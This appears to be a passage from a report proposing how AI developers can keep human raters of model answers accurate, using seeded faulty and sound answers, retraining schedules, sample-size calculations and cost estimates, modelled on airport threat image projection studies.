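Seeded items show how well raters are doing between training sessions. Airports have for years used a version called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. The basic idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

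Airports show screeners fake threats partly because real bombs are extremely rare and people often miss rare targets. Someone who almost never finds anything becomes more inclined to decide that nothing is there, which is mainly a change in criterion (C) rather than a loss of skill. Fake threats make targets more common, and the feedback gives screeners practice. Raters could have the same problem with rare faults. If one answer in a thousand is manipulative, a rater who judges 60 answers a day sees one about every 17 working days. Seeding one example a week would make such answers several times more common.

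In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores on them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their luggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

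Seeded scores can therefore give some indication of how well raters do on real work, but they may overstate it, since screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the smuggled items. A developer can use a score of 90% on seeded faults to compare raters or follow them over time, but should not assume that they catch 90% of real faults.

### How many seeded items a developer needs

Suppose a rater usually catches 80% of seeded faults, and the developer wants to know if this falls to 65%. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of seeded faults needed is

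n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

which comes to about 62. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. In practice, the developer would investigate if the rater caught 43 or fewer of the 62. This assumes that the developer already knows the old rate precisely. If it has to estimate the old rate from an equally large sample, it needs about 138 faults in each period. That is another reason to start seeding before the course.

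A rater who gets one seeded fault a day needs 62 working days, or about three months, to reach the required number, while a group of ten needs just over six days. Pooling the group's results works well when the whole group has changed, for example because everyone took the same course on the same day, but it can hide a problem with one person. If one rater in the ten drops from 80% to 50%, the group's average falls by only three points, and detecting that would take about 1,400 seeded faults.

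When results are pooled, raters should see different items or a mix of items whose difficulty is known. If ten raters all misjudge the same item, it may just be hard.

False alarms are common when a developer checks many people individually. Even if nobody's skill has changed, this test would wrongly show a fall for about five raters out of 200. It would be sensible to give an announced test to anyone who shows a fall before sending them on a course.

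Comparing raters with one another takes more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. They needed about 100 fake threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, if the average hit rate was below 90%. This is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect individuals, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 fake threats on average. At one a day, a rater would need most of a year to see that many, so a developer shouldn't cut someone's pay because of a few bad weeks.

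### Seeding sound answers

Testing raters only on items with seeded faults would reward them for flagging everything. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend that airports use measures of sensitivity rather than the hit rate alone. Measuring sensitivity requires items with nothing wrong with them, but the system that Buser and colleagues studied could not show such items, so they had no usable false-alarm figures.

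Testing raters on both faulty and sound answers can show whether they have lost skill or become more reluctant to flag. Suppose Ana used to catch 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones, and now catches 65%. If she still flags 20% of sound answers, her d', which measures how well she tells the two apart, has fallen from 1.68 to 1.23. If she now flags only 10% of sound answers, her d' is 1.67, so she is about as skilled as before but more reluctant to flag anything.

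Carelessness can also look like forgetting. If Ana guessed on half of the answers and judged the rest as well as ever, she would catch 65% of the faults and wrongly flag 35% of the sound answers. Her d' would fall to about 0.77, even though she had forgotten nothing. An announced test can reveal whether carelessness caused the drop.

### A proposed schedule

The schedule below combines fixed sessions with continuous checks. Nobody has tested it on AI raters.

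| | Daily raters | Occasional raters | Red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the course | Test with feedback | Test with feedback | Practice attack with feedback |
| About day 10 | Half-hour booster | Half-hour booster | One-hour booster with a new attack |
| Later | Half an hour at about days 30, 70, 150 and 310, then every six months | 15-minute warm-up after two weeks away, full test after three months away | One-hour session every month, retest on an old model every six months |
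| Between sessions | One faulty and one sound seeded answer a day | Two of each per working day | Record of planted weaknesses found |
| New model | Half an hour of new examples | Half an hour of new examples | Three-hour session |
| Extra training | When seeded results fall | When seeded results fall | When results on the old model fall |

The same-day test has the best supporting evidence, from the study by Capewell and colleagues. The test should include sound answers, and raters should learn which of their verdicts were right.

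The evidence for a booster is also fairly good, though nobody has compared ten days with other gaps, such as five or twenty. The booster should explain the faults again with new examples, because a new explanation worked better than the original video in the misinformation experiments. Clinical trials give some support for holding several short sessions. Duong and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators who attended at least five training sessions did significantly better than those who attended one.

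Each later session for daily raters could open with ten new faulty answers mixed with ten sound ones. A rater who catches at least seven of the faults without flagging many sound answers moves on to the next interval. Anyone else goes back to the ten-day interval. The test is crude, because a rater whose true hit rate is still 80% has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer, while one who has fallen to 65% has about an even chance of passing. The developer should therefore look at recent seeded results too. Still, wrongly failing a good rater adds only a half-hour session.

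Raters who work daily may not need every retraining session on faults they see every day. Their sessions should focus on faults that have been rare in their recent work.

Occasional raters need a different rule because they may not be working on day 30 or day 70. The length of their break matters more than the date of the course. The essay raters became less accurate after breaks, which suggests that a warm-up may not be enough, so occasional raters also get twice as many seeded answers per day. The three-month limit is stricter than the six months in the aviation rules and follows Duong and colleagues' advice on inactive evaluators.

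Red-teamers spend most of their sessions on new attacks, because old ones soon stop working. In the monthly session, one of them could demonstrate a recent successful attack, and the others could try to reproduce it on another subject. The developer can plant weaknesses in a test model and record how many each person finds and how long it takes. For the six-monthly retest, the old model should have weaknesses that the red-teamers haven't seen.

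New examples should come from the new model. Before release, the developer can collect some of its answers, have two experts judge them independently, and keep the ones they agree on. Raters can then learn the model's faults without first spending months on old checks that miss them. The schedule ties this session to the release because a quarterly session could fall just before a new model comes out and be out of date within days.

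When raters' results on seeded items fall, the developer should retest the raters on old and new answers, as suggested earlier, to find the cause before repeating any training. If they have forgotten the lesson, pairing them with an experienced colleague may help. In the trials Duong and colleagues describe, evaluators got prompt advice through a "buddy" system.

### A team of 200

An invented example shows how much time this schedule would take in the first year. The team has 140 daily raters, 40 occasional raters and 20 red-teamers. Daily raters and red-teamers work 230 eight-hour days. Occasional raters work 50 days, in ten periods separated by breaks of at least two weeks but less than three months. Raters judge 60 answers a day, or one every eight minutes. The developer releases four models that year.

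DataAnnotation, another data-labelling firm, advertises pay of $25–30 or more an hour for generalists and $50–100 or more for experts. The example uses $30 an hour for raters and $75 an hour for red-teamers, trainers and the experts who check seeded answers. It leaves out the cost of the original course and any fees a labelling firm adds.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and sessions for daily raters (5.5 hours each) | 770 | $23,100 |
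| Tests and sessions for occasional raters (6 hours each) | 240 | $7,200 |
| Tests and sessions for red-teamers (31 hours each) | 620 | $46,500 |
| Daily raters' time on seeded answers | 8,587 | $257,600 |
| Occasional raters' time on seeded answers | 1,067 | $32,000 |
| Preparing 1,800 seeded answers (half an hour each) | 900 | $67,500 |
| Trainers' preparation | 300 | $22,500 |
| **Total** | **12,484** | **$456,400** |

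The total cost is about 4% of the team's annual pay of roughly $11 million. Seeded answers account for nearly four-fifths of that cost, because raters aren't producing new data while they rate them. The tests and sessions cost only 0.7% of pay. A developer that wants to save money should therefore consider lowering the seeding rate before it cancels a booster.

Giving daily raters one faulty and one sound answer every two days would save $128,800. A group of ten would then need about 12 working days instead of six to reach 62 seeded faults, which still seems quick enough. Two extra hours of training for a group of ten would cost only $600 in pay.

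The 1,800 answers consist of 600 at the start and 300 more with each release, half of them faulty. A rater who works daily would see 460 in a year, so nobody would need to see the same answer twice.

### Objections to the schedule

Extra tests and hidden checks could tire people who already do demanding work. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. The seeded answers should replace ordinary ones instead of adding to a rater's quota, and developers should pay for the sessions. Spreading the seeded answers evenly over the day also lets a developer see whether mistakes cluster at the end. If they do, raters need breaks more than they need training. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed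 position about every 20 minutes.

Raters may also learn to recognise the seeded answers. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners considered about a third of the fake threats unrealistic. The hit rate at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but someone who worked there throughout would have seen about 2,760 fake threats from two libraries of roughly 1,000 images each.

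A developer can check whether raters have learned to recognize the seeded answers by adding new ones that are as hard for untrained people as the old ones. If raters catch 90% of the old faults and 70% of the new ones, they have probably learned the old ones. Using real model answers helps prevent this, as does retiring any seeded answer that nearly everyone catches. Immediate feedback is a harder problem because it reveals which answers were seeded, and raters can tell their colleagues. Feedback at the end of the week would protect the answers better but probably teach raters less.

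Covert tests also guard against false reassurance better than seeded answers can. Screeners who see only fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no fake is present. To prevent a similar mistake by raters, a developer could have experts recheck a random sample of ordinary answers as well, and tell raters about the real faults they missed.

A more basic objection is that retraining could make raters too alike. Developers often want to know what different people prefer, and Liu and colleagues point out that many comparisons have no true answer. A trainer who corrects every departure from the expert's view would make the data reflect the expert's taste. Seeded answers should therefore cover faults that someone can demonstrate, such as a wrong date or an invented deadline. For tone and style, Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with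 themselves. These measures don't fully settle the objection, because someone still has to decide when kindness becomes flattery. Developers should at least record when experts disagree and leave those answers out of the test.

Finally, the money might do more good if developers spent it on AI tools that help raters find faults. This is probably right for some faults. There is little point in teaching people to look for citations to papers that don't exist if a program can reliably detect them. But AI help could make the remaining faults harder to catch. If the tool removes most of the obvious faults, raters will see fewer faults overall and may become readier to let answers through. They may also trust the tool too much, a risk that overseers have to stay aware of under Article 14.

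A developer can test which is the better use of money by giving the tool to a random half of its raters and comparing how the two halves do on the same seeded answers, including some that the tool gets wrong.
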